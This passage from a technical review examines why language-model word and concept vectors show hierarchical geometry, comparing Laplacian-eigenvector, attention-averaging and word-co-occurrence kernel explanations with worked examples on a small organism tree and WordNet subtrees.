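The energy is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is lowest when all the weight falls on the smallest one. The list with the lowest energy is therefore the smoothest non-constant eigenvector. Among lists perpendicular to the first, the next eigenvector has the lowest energy, and so on. In the organism tree, the first list separates plants from animals and has an energy of 0.27.

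Low energy alone is not a reason to prefer the truncated embedding. For several arrangements of the organism tree, the table gives the energy divided by the total variance.

| Arrangement of the seven nodes | Energy / variance |
|---|---|
| Seven perpendicular unit vectors, unrelated to the tree | 2.00 |
| Complete, scaled Laplacian embedding | 0.88 |
| Three smoothest eigenvectors, scaled | 0.52 |
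| Smoothest eigenvector only | 0.27 |

If a model started with unrelated vectors and learned a perfect Pythagorean embedding, its energy would fall by more than half. Falling energy shows that neighbours have moved closer together, but it doesn't show how many eigenvectors the model has kept.

### Walking through a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. (Core Francisco Park led this work. Kiho Park led the work on concept vectors.) They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour at every step. For words arranged in a ring, they used random pairs of neighbours instead. They then averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and computed the principal components of these averages.

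With a long enough context, the first two components showed the grid or the ring. For the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model began to assign high probability to valid next words.

To test whether the model uses these components, Park, Lee and colleagues replaced the component values in one word's activation with those from another's. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word.

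| Graph | Cosine of components 1 and 2 with the eigenvectors | Neighbour predicted, no change | Two components changed | Three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 0.950, 0.954 | 17% | 57% | 68% |
| Ring | 0.942, 0.930 | 20% | 61% | 77% |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.745, 0.755 | 7% | 30% | 42% |

The components clearly influence the predictions. But the third adds 11 to 16 percentage points, so the model's information about the graph extends beyond the two smoothest eigenvectors.

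The leading components also don't always reflect the graph. When Park, Lee and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A later study, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), repeats the graph-tracing task and finds that models often can't use such representations flexibly.

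Park, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly minimises an energy, and they prove a theorem that links this to the plots. If a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy while the sizes of its main components stay above certain unequal minimum values, its principal components are the Laplacian eigenvectors, smoothest first. The minimum values are assumptions, so the theorem determines the components' directions but not their variances. The complete, scaled embedding has the same principal components, so a cosine of 0.95 with an eigenvector is good evidence that a model has learned the graph, but weak evidence that it has dropped the other eigenvectors.

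### Why attention favours smooth components

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (July 2025), Yang, Tanaka and Hu attribute both the smooth geometry and the falling energy to repeated averaging, rather than to energy minimisation. They object that energy minimisation doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy, and that the energy never reaches zero although zero is easy to achieve.

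The argument has two steps. Within a layer, all the occurrences of a word approach a single vector as the context grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√k at position k. From layer to layer, attention then mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Let M be the normalised adjacency matrix, in which the entry for two joined nodes is the weight of their edge divided by the square root of the product of their total weights. Its top eigenvectors are the smoothest ones of a normalised version of the Laplacian. If a layer gives a share a of its attention to earlier occurrences of the same word and a share b to the word's neighbours, it multiplies a component with eigenvalue μ by

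a + bμ.

Smooth components have the largest μ, so they dominate after many layers. By the theorem, the ratio of the remaining components to the leading ones tends to zero as first the context length and then the number of layers goes to infinity.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu assume this pattern of attention instead of deriving it from training. They report that the kinds of connection they assume account for more than 70 per cent of the attention in real models. They must also assume that the feed-forward blocks do not amplify the rough components too much.

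The theory explains some details that the energy account does not. The weights in M depend on how often the walk visits each word, which explains why the edges of the grid are slightly compressed in the model's activations. The theory also predicts that occasional errors will have little effect on the model, because a random jump mostly adds rough components. When Yang, Tanaka and Hu replaced 1 per cent of the steps with jumps to random words, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions still came to follow the grid almost perfectly.

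### Months, years and maps

Both of these studies concern graphs that a model meets in its context. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain similar shapes that come from ordinary training text. They start with simple models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) the frequency of word i. Earlier work had shown that such models learn the top eigenvectors of the matrix with entries

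2(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance.

For the months, these entries depend almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the year, so moving every month forward by one leaves the matrix almost unchanged. The eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves around the year, in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and the smoothest pair puts the months on a circle. The Laplacian of a ring has the same symmetry and the same eigenvectors. A circle of months is therefore evidence of symmetry in the text, but doesn't show that the model computes anything like a Laplacian.

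The same reasoning predicts that historical years lie along a curve and that a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from the vectors of places. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these predictions in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The months still formed a circle when they removed every sentence containing two month names, provided the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the season, which are enough to place the months.

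For years, the co-occurrence entries fall off roughly as exp(−t/s), where t is the time between two years and s is a constant. This gives an unexpected link to perpendicular edges. If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the matrix, the squared distance between two years is

2(1 − exp(−t/s)),

which is almost proportional to t when t is much shorter than s. With s equal to ten years, the squared distance across two years is 1.9 times the distance across one. It would be exactly 2 in a Pythagorean embedding of a chain, and 4 on a straight line. The angle between successive steps is about 93 degrees. The leading components still show a smooth curve, because the right angles come from the finer waves, which Karkada and colleagues call ripples. Even in the setting where the spectral account works best, keeping all the components produces nearly perpendicular steps.

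### The smoothest eigenvectors of a tree

The prediction is less definite for a tree. In the organism tree, the two sibling contrasts, flower against tree and bird against fish, share an eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is equally smooth. Minimising energy therefore determines the plane that the two eigenvectors span, but not the individual eigenvectors. If we keep only one direction in this plane, the distances between categories depend on which direction we choose. We could separate flower from tree and merge bird with fish, or do the reverse.

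Giving each of the four leaves two children makes the problem worse. The new tree has 15 nodes, and its smallest nonzero eigenvalues are 0.097 once, 0.268 twice and 1 five times. Four of the five eigenvectors for 1 separate the new pairs of siblings. The fifth has values of −4, −2, 0 and 1 from the root down to the leaves, so it separates general concepts from specific ones. Any mixture of the five is equally smooth, so a component may combine differences between siblings with differences in depth, and the expected order from coarse to fine does not hold at the last level.

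The theorem of Yang, Tanaka and Hu has a stronger consequence for the organism tree, which in the limit would collapse onto a line, with flower and tree at one point and bird and fish at another. After the constant, the top eigenvector of their matrix separates plants from animals and has μ ≈ 0.71. The two sibling contrasts have μ = 0, as does a contrast between organism and the leaves. If half the attention goes to the word itself and half to its neighbours, each layer multiplies the plant–animal component by 0.85 and the sibling contrasts by 0.5, so after ten layers the sibling contrasts would have shrunk by a factor of about 200 relative to the plant–animal component. A square grid avoids this collapse because its two leading components have equal eigenvalues, so neither shrinks relative to the other.

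Tracing a tree in context, with a different word at every node, including the inner ones, would therefore be a demanding test. Park, Lee and colleagues used two kinds of grid and a ring but no tree, so their results don't show whether siblings would merge or whether the steps from parent to child would be perpendicular.

### Memorising a tree

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied trees stored in a model's weights instead of its context. Their main example is the path-star graph, a tree in which many separate paths of equal length leave the root. They trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of neighbouring nodes. They also trained the models to write out the path from the root to a given leaf, using 75 per cent of the leaves.

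The first step of such a path is the hardest, because the model must choose which of up to 10,000 branches leads to the leaf. If the model stored each edge separately, as in a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back from the leaf node by node, without writing out the intermediate steps. Yet the models chose the right branch for unseen leaves with up to 100 per cent accuracy, even when training scored only the first step.

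The likely reason is that a leaf's embedding is more similar to the embedding of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. This pattern also appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained only on pairs of neighbours, though it was weaker in transformers. When they froze the embeddings at random values, the model failed to learn the paths. They call storage through such similarities geometric memory, and storage in a lookup table associative memory.

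Research from 2025 to 2026 links geometric memory to the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors. For a path-star with four paths of three edges each, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.198 and occurs three times. The three corresponding eigenvectors place the root at the centre and send each path along a straight line towards a corner of a regular tetrahedron. The complete embedding gives different angles.

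| Cosine between | Three smoothest eigenvectors | Complete embedding, root at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| A leaf and the first node of its path | 1 | 0.58 |
| A leaf and the first node of another path | −0.33 | 0 |
| Two successive steps along a path | 1 | 0 |

In both arrangements, a leaf is closer in direction to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths. The similarity that Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured therefore rules out a lookup over random embeddings, but it would fit perpendicular edges equally well. Measuring the angle between successive steps would distinguish the two arrangements.

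For the large graphs, the embeddings also have too few dimensions to hold all the smoothest eigenvectors. With 10,000 equal paths, 9,999 eigenvectors share the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, but these models' embeddings have only 384 or 784 dimensions. Because the eigenvalues are equal, the spectrum doesn't determine which of these eigenvectors a model should use. The model may give each path its own nearly random direction, which is enough to find the right branch.

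The best evidence for truncation comes from a much simpler network, which scores two nodes by the inner product of their embeddings and has no layers in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave it 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes in the graph and enough to represent every eigenvector. The embeddings still kept only a few smooth eigenvectors, and just two on a ring or a grid. At the start of training, each component shrinks at a rate that grows with its eigenvalue, so the rough ones fade first. The shrinking stops before the smooth components vanish. Measurements and a partial proof support this explanation.

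On small graphs, transformers truncated less cleanly than the simple network and learned messier embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that some associative memory is mixed in. The result also depends on the training settings. When they trained a three-layer network on a ring with a low learning rate and large random starting values, it learned perpendicular embeddings with no trace of the graph. They also warn that the method used to make three-dimensional plots may add large-scale structure that the embeddings lack.

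### From coarse to fine

An older theory explains the order in which a network learns a hierarchy and why it might keep only part of it. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied linear networks with one hidden layer that learn which features belong to which items. These networks learn the singular vectors of the table of items and features, which play the role of eigenvectors for a rectangular table. They learn the vectors with larger singular values first, and the time needed to learn each one is roughly inversely proportional to its singular value.

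Suppose a table lists the features of flower, tree, bird and fish, and each item has one feature shared by all organisms, one shared by its branch and one of its own. The table's singular values are 2.65 for the component common to all four items, 1.73 for plants against animals, and 1 for each sibling contrast. The network therefore learns to separate plants from animals in about 58 per cent of the time it needs to separate flower from tree. If training stops between those two points, the result is a truncated embedding. If training continues, the network reproduces the whole table, in which each item's features are perpendicular unit steps down the hierarchy. In this theory, the smooth picture describes an earlier stage of training and the orthogonal picture a later stage of the same run.

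Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that with a squared-error loss, this network eventually learns all the components unless training stops early or the hidden layer is too narrow, in which case it keeps only the leading ones. Language models train with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct next token. With that loss, their simple network kept only the leading components even without early stopping or a narrow hidden layer.

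In *Implicit geometry of next-token prediction* (2025), Yize Zhao, Christos Thrampoulidis and their co-authors studied the same loss in networks with separate input and output vectors. They analysed a regularised approximation of the training process. The vectors grow without limit while their directions converge, again to those of a singular value decomposition.

If a network with separate input and output vectors learned only from the edges of a tree, nothing would favour smooth components over zigzags, which place parents and children on opposite sides. In a tree, nodes at even depth have neighbours only at odd depth, so reversing the signs of an adjacency matrix eigenvector at all odd depths gives another eigenvector, with eigenvalue −μ instead of μ. Singular values are the absolute values of these eigenvalues, so every smooth component has an equally strong zigzag partner. Noroozizadeh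 and colleagues found such zigzags in models with separate vectors and in deeper models. The zigzags usually disappeared when they added pairs in which a node follows itself.

### Tree findings that a truncated embedding predicts

Much of the evidence from language models fits a truncated Laplacian embedding as well as a complete one.

| Finding | Truncated | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Leading components split a hierarchy from coarse to fine | yes | yes |
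| Siblings form a simplex | yes, if it keeps all tied eigenvectors | yes |
| Siblings have more similar vectors than distant concepts | yes | yes |
| A concept is perpendicular to the step to its child, if its vector is the average of its descendants | yes, in symmetrical trees | yes, in symmetrical trees |
| A spanning tree recovers the edges of a syntax tree | yes, in small examples | yes |

The similarity of siblings even favours the spectral account over the exact theory of concept vectors, which doesn't predict it.

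An embedding that keeps only the lowest few eigenvectors has too few dimensions to separate many categories. Most of the WordNet noun concepts tested in Gemma-2B have a vector that separates their members from other words. If k mutually exclusive concepts each have such a vector, and each vector gives members of the other concepts a score of zero, the k vectors must be linearly independent, so the embedding needs at least k eigenvectors. Perfectly reconstructing an invented taxonomy, as in *Latent Taxonomies*, likewise requires the model to keep the finest splits. Giving every split in a balanced binary tree its own direction takes one eigenvector fewer than the number of leaves, which is half of all the non-constant eigenvectors.

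The remaining failures involve inner nodes that have their own vectors. In the organism tree, keeping only three eigenvectors shortens every edge and removes the right angles between successive steps. Syntax trees have a word at every inner node, but the standard probe scores don't measure these angles. The edge lengths that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT also don't match the exact Pythagorean embedding.

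## Word co-occurrence as a common source of both patterns, 2026

In May 2026, Nava and Wyart proposed that training produces both the right angles and the coarse-to-fine splits because nouns that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. This explanation involves neither steering nor a preference for smoothness. They derived the splits from the co-occurrence assumption and found that it also reproduces the right angles between parent concepts and the steps to their children. The derivation is sound for symmetrical trees, but it implies an arrangement that differs from both the Pythagorean embedding and the truncated Laplacian one. The published tests mostly measure properties that all three share.

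### How often related words meet

The theory starts from the co-occurrence matrix that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months. If two words occur near each other R times as often as chance predicts, their entry in this matrix is

2(R − 1)/(R + 1).

The matrix entry for two words ranges from −2, if they never occur together, to just under 2. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and the embedding has enough dimensions, the matrix equals the Gram matrix of word2vec-style vectors.

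Nava and Wyart counted nouns in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. Two words counted as neighbours if they were at most 16 words apart, and closer pairs had more weight. For each WordNet distance from 0 to 6, they sampled 5,000 pairs of nouns and averaged the matrix entries. The averages fall roughly exponentially with the tree distance d, and the fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d).

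A function of distance like f is called a kernel. Each additional edge multiplies f by r = exp(−1.235), or about 0.29. If the Gram matrix follows the kernel exactly, the squared distance between the vectors of two words d edges apart is 2(f(0) − f(d)).

| Edges between the words | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.967 | 120 times | 0 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.80 times | 2.79 |
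| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 times | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.05 times | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 times | 3.91 |

The theory replaces each entry of the matrix with the average for all word pairs at the same distance in the tree. It assumes that these averages are positive and fall with each additional edge between the words. Close pairs also tend to have a more specific lowest common ancestor, which could explain the fall, so Nava and Wyart grouped pairs by the depth of that ancestor. Co-occurrence still fell with distance within each group. Individual pairs can be far from the average, and the theory treats these deviations as noise.

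### Eigenvectors that follow the tree

Swapping "flower" and "tree" in the organism tree leaves all distances unchanged, and so does swapping the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch. If the kernel holds exactly for this tree, the eigenvectors of the matrix inherit this symmetry.

Nava and Wyart divide the lists of numbers on the nodes into two kinds. A scaling mode has the same value at all nodes of a level. A split mode has opposite values on the two sides of one branching and is zero outside the subtree below it. Split modes resemble Haar wavelets, the step-shaped functions that engineers use to separate coarse from fine detail in a signal.

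One split assigns 1 to flower, −1 to tree and 0 to every other node. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives f(4) − f(4) = 0 at bird, because bird is equally far from flower and tree. The same holds for every node except flower and tree. The result is f(0) − f(2) at flower and the negative of that at tree, so the split is an eigenvector with eigenvalue f(0) − f(2) = 1.80.

The cancellation works at every branching, so the matrix turns a split at one branching into another split at the same branching. It also turns a list that is constant on each level into another such list, because nodes on the same level have the same distances to the rest of the tree. It follows that the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each combines either only scaling modes or only splits at a single branching (Theorem 1). In the organism tree, three eigenvectors combine scaling modes, two combine splits at organism,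 and the remaining two are the splits at plant and at animal. These last two have the same eigenvalue, as they do for the Laplacian, so mixtures of them are also eigenvectors and the separate splits have to be chosen.

### Why the coarse splits come first

Theorem 1 holds for any function of distance, even an increasing one. Theorem 2, on the order of the eigenvectors, requires the kernel to be positive and decreasing.

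If all entries of a symmetric matrix are positive, the entries of its leading eigenvector all have the same sign, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem. A split has both positive and negative entries, so the leading eigenvector must be a combination of scaling modes. With the fitted kernel, its values are 1 at organism, 0.97 at plant and animal, and 0.59 at the leaves, so it distinguishes levels but not branches.

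A similar argument applies to the splits at one branching. For any two levels below it, nodes on opposite sides are further apart than nodes on the same side, so they co-occur less often. The matrix for these splits therefore also has only positive entries, and its leading eigenvector has one sign on one side of the branching and the opposite sign on the other. For the split at organism, one side contains plant, flower and tree, and the other contains animal, bird and fish.

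The order runs from coarse to fine because the matrix for a taller subtree contains the matrix for a shorter one. For the split between flower and tree, the matrix is the single number 1.80. For the split at organism, it has two rows, (1.80, 0.74) and (0.74, 2.11), where the first row and column stand for plant against animal and the second for the leaves below them. The first entry is again 1.80 because plant and animal, like flower and tree, are siblings. Adding a row and column to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue, which here rises from 1.80 to 2.71. Each additional level below a branching adds another row and column, so the leading split of a taller subtree always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter one.

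Theorem 2 orders only the leading split at each branching. The second eigenvector for the split at organism gives plant the opposite sign from its two children, and its eigenvalue is only 1.20. The theorem also doesn't determine where the remaining scaling modes fall. The next one has an eigenvalue of 1.73 with the fitted kernel, just below the sibling splits. In a binary tree with 15 nodes, its eigenvalue rises to 2.20, which puts it before the four finest splits, which stay at 1.80. A component that separates general words from specific ones can therefore interrupt the sequence from coarse to fine even without noise.

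Nava and Wyart use a theorem that limits how far noise can rotate a group of eigenvectors. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the size of the noise divided by the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the nearest other eigenvalue. In the organism tree, this gap is 0.76 for the coarsest split but only 0.07 between the sibling splits and the second scaling mode. Moderate noise would therefore leave the coarsest split nearly intact but mix the sibling splits with the second scaling mode.

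### From the kernel to the Laplacian

The exponential kernel is closely related to the Laplacian. Write the matrix entry for two nodes d edges apart as αrᵈ, where α is 1.967 and r is 0.29 in the fitted case. For any tree, the inverse of this matrix is

((1 − r²)I + r²D − rA) / (α(1 − r²)),

where I is the identity matrix. Nagar (2017), in *Eigenvalue monotonicity of q-Laplacians of trees along a poset*, credits the formula to Bapat, Lal and Pati. Das and Mohanty (2025), in *The exponential distance matrix of bi-block graphs*, extend it to a class of graphs that includes trees as the simplest case. Graph theorists call the numerator the q-Laplacian, with q in place of r. It equals the identity matrix at r = 0 and the ordinary Laplacian, D − A, at r = 1.

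A path of three nodes is enough to check the formula. Leaving out α, the kernel matrix has the rows

(1, r, r²), (r, 1, r), (r², r, 1),

and the numerator has the rows

(1, −r, 0), (−r, 1 + r², −r), (0, −r, 1).

Multiplying the first row of the kernel matrix by the three columns of the numerator gives 1 − r², −r + r(1 + r²) − r³ = 0, and −r² + r² = 0. The middle row gives 0, 1 − r² and 0, and the last row gives 0, 0 and 1 − r². The product is therefore 1 − r² times the identity, as the formula requires. As r approaches 1, the rows of the numerator approach (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), the rows of the path's Laplacian.

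A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, in reverse order. The leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are therefore the unit lists x for which the numerator gives the smallest values of

r Σ (x(i) − x(j))² + (1 − r) Σ (1 + r − r·n(i)) x(i)²,

where the first sum runs over edges, the second over nodes, and n(i) is the number of neighbours of node i. The first sum is the Dirichlet energy from the previous section. The second adds a cost for large values, and this cost is lower at nodes with more neighbours. With the fitted r, the factor on x(i)² is 0.71 for a leaf, 0.50 for organism and 0.30 for plant or animal.

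As a result, the eigenvector for the coarsest split is 1.15 times as large at plant as at flower. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector of the Laplacian has the opposite order, with 0.73 at plant and 1 at flower. The two eigenvectors are otherwise very similar, with a cosine of 0.98.

If r is close to 1, 1 − rᵈ is approximately (1 − r)d, so squared distances are nearly proportional to tree distances and the points approach a Pythagorean embedding. If r is close to 0, all pairs of points are nearly equally far apart. The complete, scaled Laplacian embedding and the regular simplex are therefore the two ends of one family, apart from overall size and position. For the historical years in the previous section, r was about 0.90 per year, because the decay constant was ten years. The fitted value for WordNet was 0.29 per edge, which is much closer to the simplex end.

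### Nearly a regular simplex

Words one edge apart in the organism tree have a squared distance of 2.79, and words four edges apart have a squared distance of 3.91, far from the 1 to 4 ratio of a Pythagorean embedding. The tree's seven words form an almost regular simplex in six dimensions, with neighbours in the tree slightly closer together. This is because a noun appears near itself about 120 times as often as chance would predict, but near its parent less than twice as often, so the diagonal dominates the matrix.

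After centring, the share of the variance in each component lies between those of the Laplacian embedding and a regular simplex.

| What the component separates | Complete, scaled Laplacian | Fitted kernel | Regular simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant side from animal side | 54% | 26% | 17% |
| Flower from tree and bird from fish, together | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| General from specific words | 9% | 17% | 17% |
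| The other two components | 7% | 22% | 33% |

The coarsest split still comes first but accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. With the fitted kernel, centring moves the component that separates general from specific words slightly ahead of each sibling split.

Siblings are always two edges apart, so any kernel places the members of a category at the corners of a regular simplex. With the fitted kernel, the squared distance between siblings is 3.60. Bird and tree, which belong to different branches, have a squared distance of 3.91, only 8 per cent more. A set of unrelated nouns would therefore form almost the same shape as a set of siblings, which is consistent with the results for nonsense categories in Gemma. Evidence for a hierarchy has to come from the small differences between these distances, or from eigenvectors that combine many of them.

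### Right angles that any kernel produces

Some right angles say nothing about the kernel. Consider the difference between the vectors for plant and animal and the difference between those for bird and fish. Under any kernel, their inner product is

f(3) − f(3) − f(1) + f(1) = 0,

because plant is equally far from bird and fish, and so is animal. The result doesn't depend on the values of f, which need not even decrease. By the symmetry behind Theorem 1, any two splits at different branchings of a symmetrical tree are likewise perpendicular. The truncated Laplacian embedding of the organism tree has the same right angle, so finding it in a model can't decide between the accounts. The right angle between animal and the difference between bird and fish is equally uninformative, since f(1) − f(1) is also 0.

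The angles between steps along the edges are more useful, provided that each vector represents one word rather than an average over a category.

| Measurement on the word vectors | Pythagorean embedding | Three smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors, scaled | Fitted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of plant − animal with bird − fish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of organism-to-animal with animal-to-bird | 0 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
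| Cosine of animal-to-bird with animal-to-fish | 0 | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| Squared distance bird–fish, relative to animal–bird | 2 | 3.62 | 1.29 |

For an exponential kernel, the two cosines are −(1 − r)/2 and (1 − r)/2, so both approach 0 as r approaches 1. Neither depends on the choice of origin, but the kernel's cosine of −0.60 between the vector for animal and the step from animal to bird does.

These differences largely disappear when averages replace single words. If each parent is the average of the leaves below it, the step from organism to animal is a coarse split and the step from animal to bird is a fine one, so the two are perpendicular. All four right angles in Park and colleagues' Theorem 8 then hold exactly in the organism tree under any kernel. Including the word "animal" in its own category changes the angles only slightly, and the cosine between the vector for animal and the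 step to bird becomes −0.04.

The kernel's predictions differ from those of Park and colleagues' exact theory for related words outside a category. In that theory, "fish" and "tree" both score zero on the vector for "bird". With the fitted kernel, fish scores 0.085 and tree 0.007, relative to a score of 1 for bird. The kernel thus accounts for the similarity between sibling concepts in Gemma.

### Tests on WordNet subtrees

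Nava and Wyart tested the theory on binary subtrees of WordNet with 15 nodes and three levels of branching. They first removed concepts without a suitable word, connecting each removed concept's children to its nearest remaining ancestor. They found 21 concepts, such as organism and cognition, that could be the root of such a subtree, and sampled up to 5,000 subtrees for each.

They compared each subtree's predicted Gram matrix with two measured ones. One came from word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions, the other from Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors after centring and whitening. Because of the ties between eigenvalues, they compared the spaces that the leading eigenvectors span rather than the eigenvectors themselves. If the columns of U are the top k measured eigenvectors and those of V the top k predicted ones, the alignment is

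g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The alignment is 1 if the two spaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if two three-dimensional spaces share a plane and their remaining directions are perpendicular, it is 2/3. For a random space in 15 dimensions, the average alignment is k/15, so Nava and Wyart add up the excess over k/15 for all k from 1 to 15. The highest possible total is 7.

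For both kinds of vectors, the alignment was well above that of a control that shuffled all words in the vocabulary. It was also above that of a stricter control, which kept the 15 vectors of each subtree and shuffled only their positions in it. The second control rules out the possibility that any set of related words would score well however they were arranged.

The results were similar when a power law replaced the exponential kernel and when Gemma's vectors were not whitened. The splits therefore depend less on the choice of inner product than the right angles do. Those angles shifted away from 90 degrees when Park and colleagues omitted whitening. With smaller subtrees of seven nodes, the alignment exceeded the stricter control for most of the 144 available roots. In the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the alignment was above the controls but much weaker than in the unembedding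 vectors.

The two main comparisons support different parts of the theory. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec-style vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix instead of training them. Good alignment there means that the averages describe individual subtrees reasonably well. It doesn't test whether training would find such vectors. For that, they rely on earlier results about a simplified version of word2vec. Gemma is a better test because its vectors come from ordinary training on other text.

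None of the tests compares the kernel with the Laplacian, and this measure would barely distinguish them. In the organism tree, the Laplacian's four smoothest eigenvectors, including the constant one, have an alignment of 0.97 with the kernel's leading four. The measure also leaves out how much variance each eigenvector has, which is where the kernel and the Laplacian differ most. The lengths and angles of steps in Gemma would be a sharper test and require only the vectors already in use. Thousands of subtrees under one root share many words, so the number of roots is a better guide than the number of subtrees to how much independent evidence there is.

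### Park's diagnostic without a language model

Nava and Wyart also built synthetic vectors from the fitted kernel alone, keeping the leading 2,048 eigenvectors. They then used these vectors to repeat Park and colleagues' test of the angle between a parent's vector and the step from it to its child's vector, including its use of separate 70 per cent samples of words.

The cosines were close to zero in both Gemma and the synthetic vectors, and far from zero when a random concept replaced the parent. Shuffling all the word vectors also moved them away from zero. Words held out of the estimate scored higher on their concept's vector than random words did, and the synthetic vectors gave the same pattern with more scatter. Even without noise, the synthetic angles were not exactly right angles, and the calculation above for the word "animal" shows one reason.

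No language model produced the synthetic vectors and nobody optimised them for steering, so this diagnostic can't serve as evidence for a mechanism devoted to hierarchies. The experiment is also weak evidence for this particular kernel, since other kernels give the same right angles in a symmetrical tree. The separate samples add only the requirement, also seen in the earlier controls, that words in a category have enough in common. Truncation probably helps meet this requirement. An exact embedding of the kernel would need 11,735 dimensions, one for each noun in the study, because the matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Keeping 2,048 of them discards mostly fine distinctions and so makes related words more alike.

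Nava and Wyart go further in their conclusion, writing that the geometry may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". The experiments show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but they do not rule out that a model's need to change one concept at a time also plays a part. The two explanations are compatible. A model trained to predict text has to reflect which words appear together, and vectors that do so may, as a by-product, allow one concept to be steered without affecting others. A test to separate the explanations would need words whose place in the hierarchy conflicts with their co-occurrence, such as close relatives in WordNet that seldom appear in the same texts. Nava and Wyart did not run such a test.

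### Ambiguous words and uneven branches

The choice of words favours the theory. Nava and Wyart started with 17,566 nouns that each match a single Gemma token. They matched each WordNet concept with the word that most clearly expresses it and removed concepts without a clear choice, which left 11,735 word-concept pairs. A word like "board" could stand for only one of its meanings, although its co-occurrence counts and unembedding vector mix all of them. Nava and Wyart list the use of context to represent ambiguous words as a question for future work.

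The proofs also extend from binary trees to trees in which all nodes on a level have the same number of children, but real taxonomies such as WordNet are less regular. Suppose bird has a child, owl, and fish has none. The words bird and fish still differ in a direction perpendicular to the difference between plant and animal, because the distances among those four words haven't changed. But if we represent the bird branch by the average of bird and owl, its difference from fish makes an angle of about 87 degrees with the difference between plant and animal under the fitted kernel. Deviations of this size would be hard to notice in a noisy model. Sampling binary subtrees doesn't test the effect of irregularity, because each subtree is symmetrical by construction.

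### Work since May 2026

The paper appears in the ICML 2026 programme under a slightly broader title, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Three later papers are relevant to its theory, although none is a direct reply.

Long stretches of text almost never repeat, so most contexts in a model's training data have only one observed next word and share none with other contexts, which is a possible objection to the co-occurrence explanation. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) reproduced this situation with artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, and the label for red circles has no built-in relation to the one for red squares. Early in training,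 inputs that shared more attributes still had more similar representations. With enough model capacity and training time, this structure faded and the groups of representations for the eight labels approached a regular simplex.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a network can find similarities that are absent from the next-word statistics of its contexts. This doesn't refute Nava and Wyart's theory, which concerns pairs of words. In the artificial language, "dark red" and "light red" both occur with the labels for red circles and red squares, so their relationship can still be found in their pairwise statistics. The experiment shows that a hierarchy-like geometry can be temporary, and that a regular simplex may remain after it disappears.

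Hidden layers change a word's vector step by step. Accounts based on corpus statistics, including Nava and Wyart's, instead describe a static geometry, as Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) point out in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. As an alternative, they averaged how much each token attends to every other token over a whole corpus. Starting from the input embeddings, they applied these averages and the model's own feed-forward blocks layer by layer. This reproduced the path of each token's average activation in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and did so more accurately than a version based on co-occurrence.

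Adler and colleagues also found that the average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may explain why co-occurrence predicts as much as it does. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing attention with its average left the loss on real text unchanged early in training. The replacement began to raise the loss at about the stage when models learn to copy patterns from their context. This suggests that corpus averages describe models well early in training, but that models later add computations that depend on the particular text.

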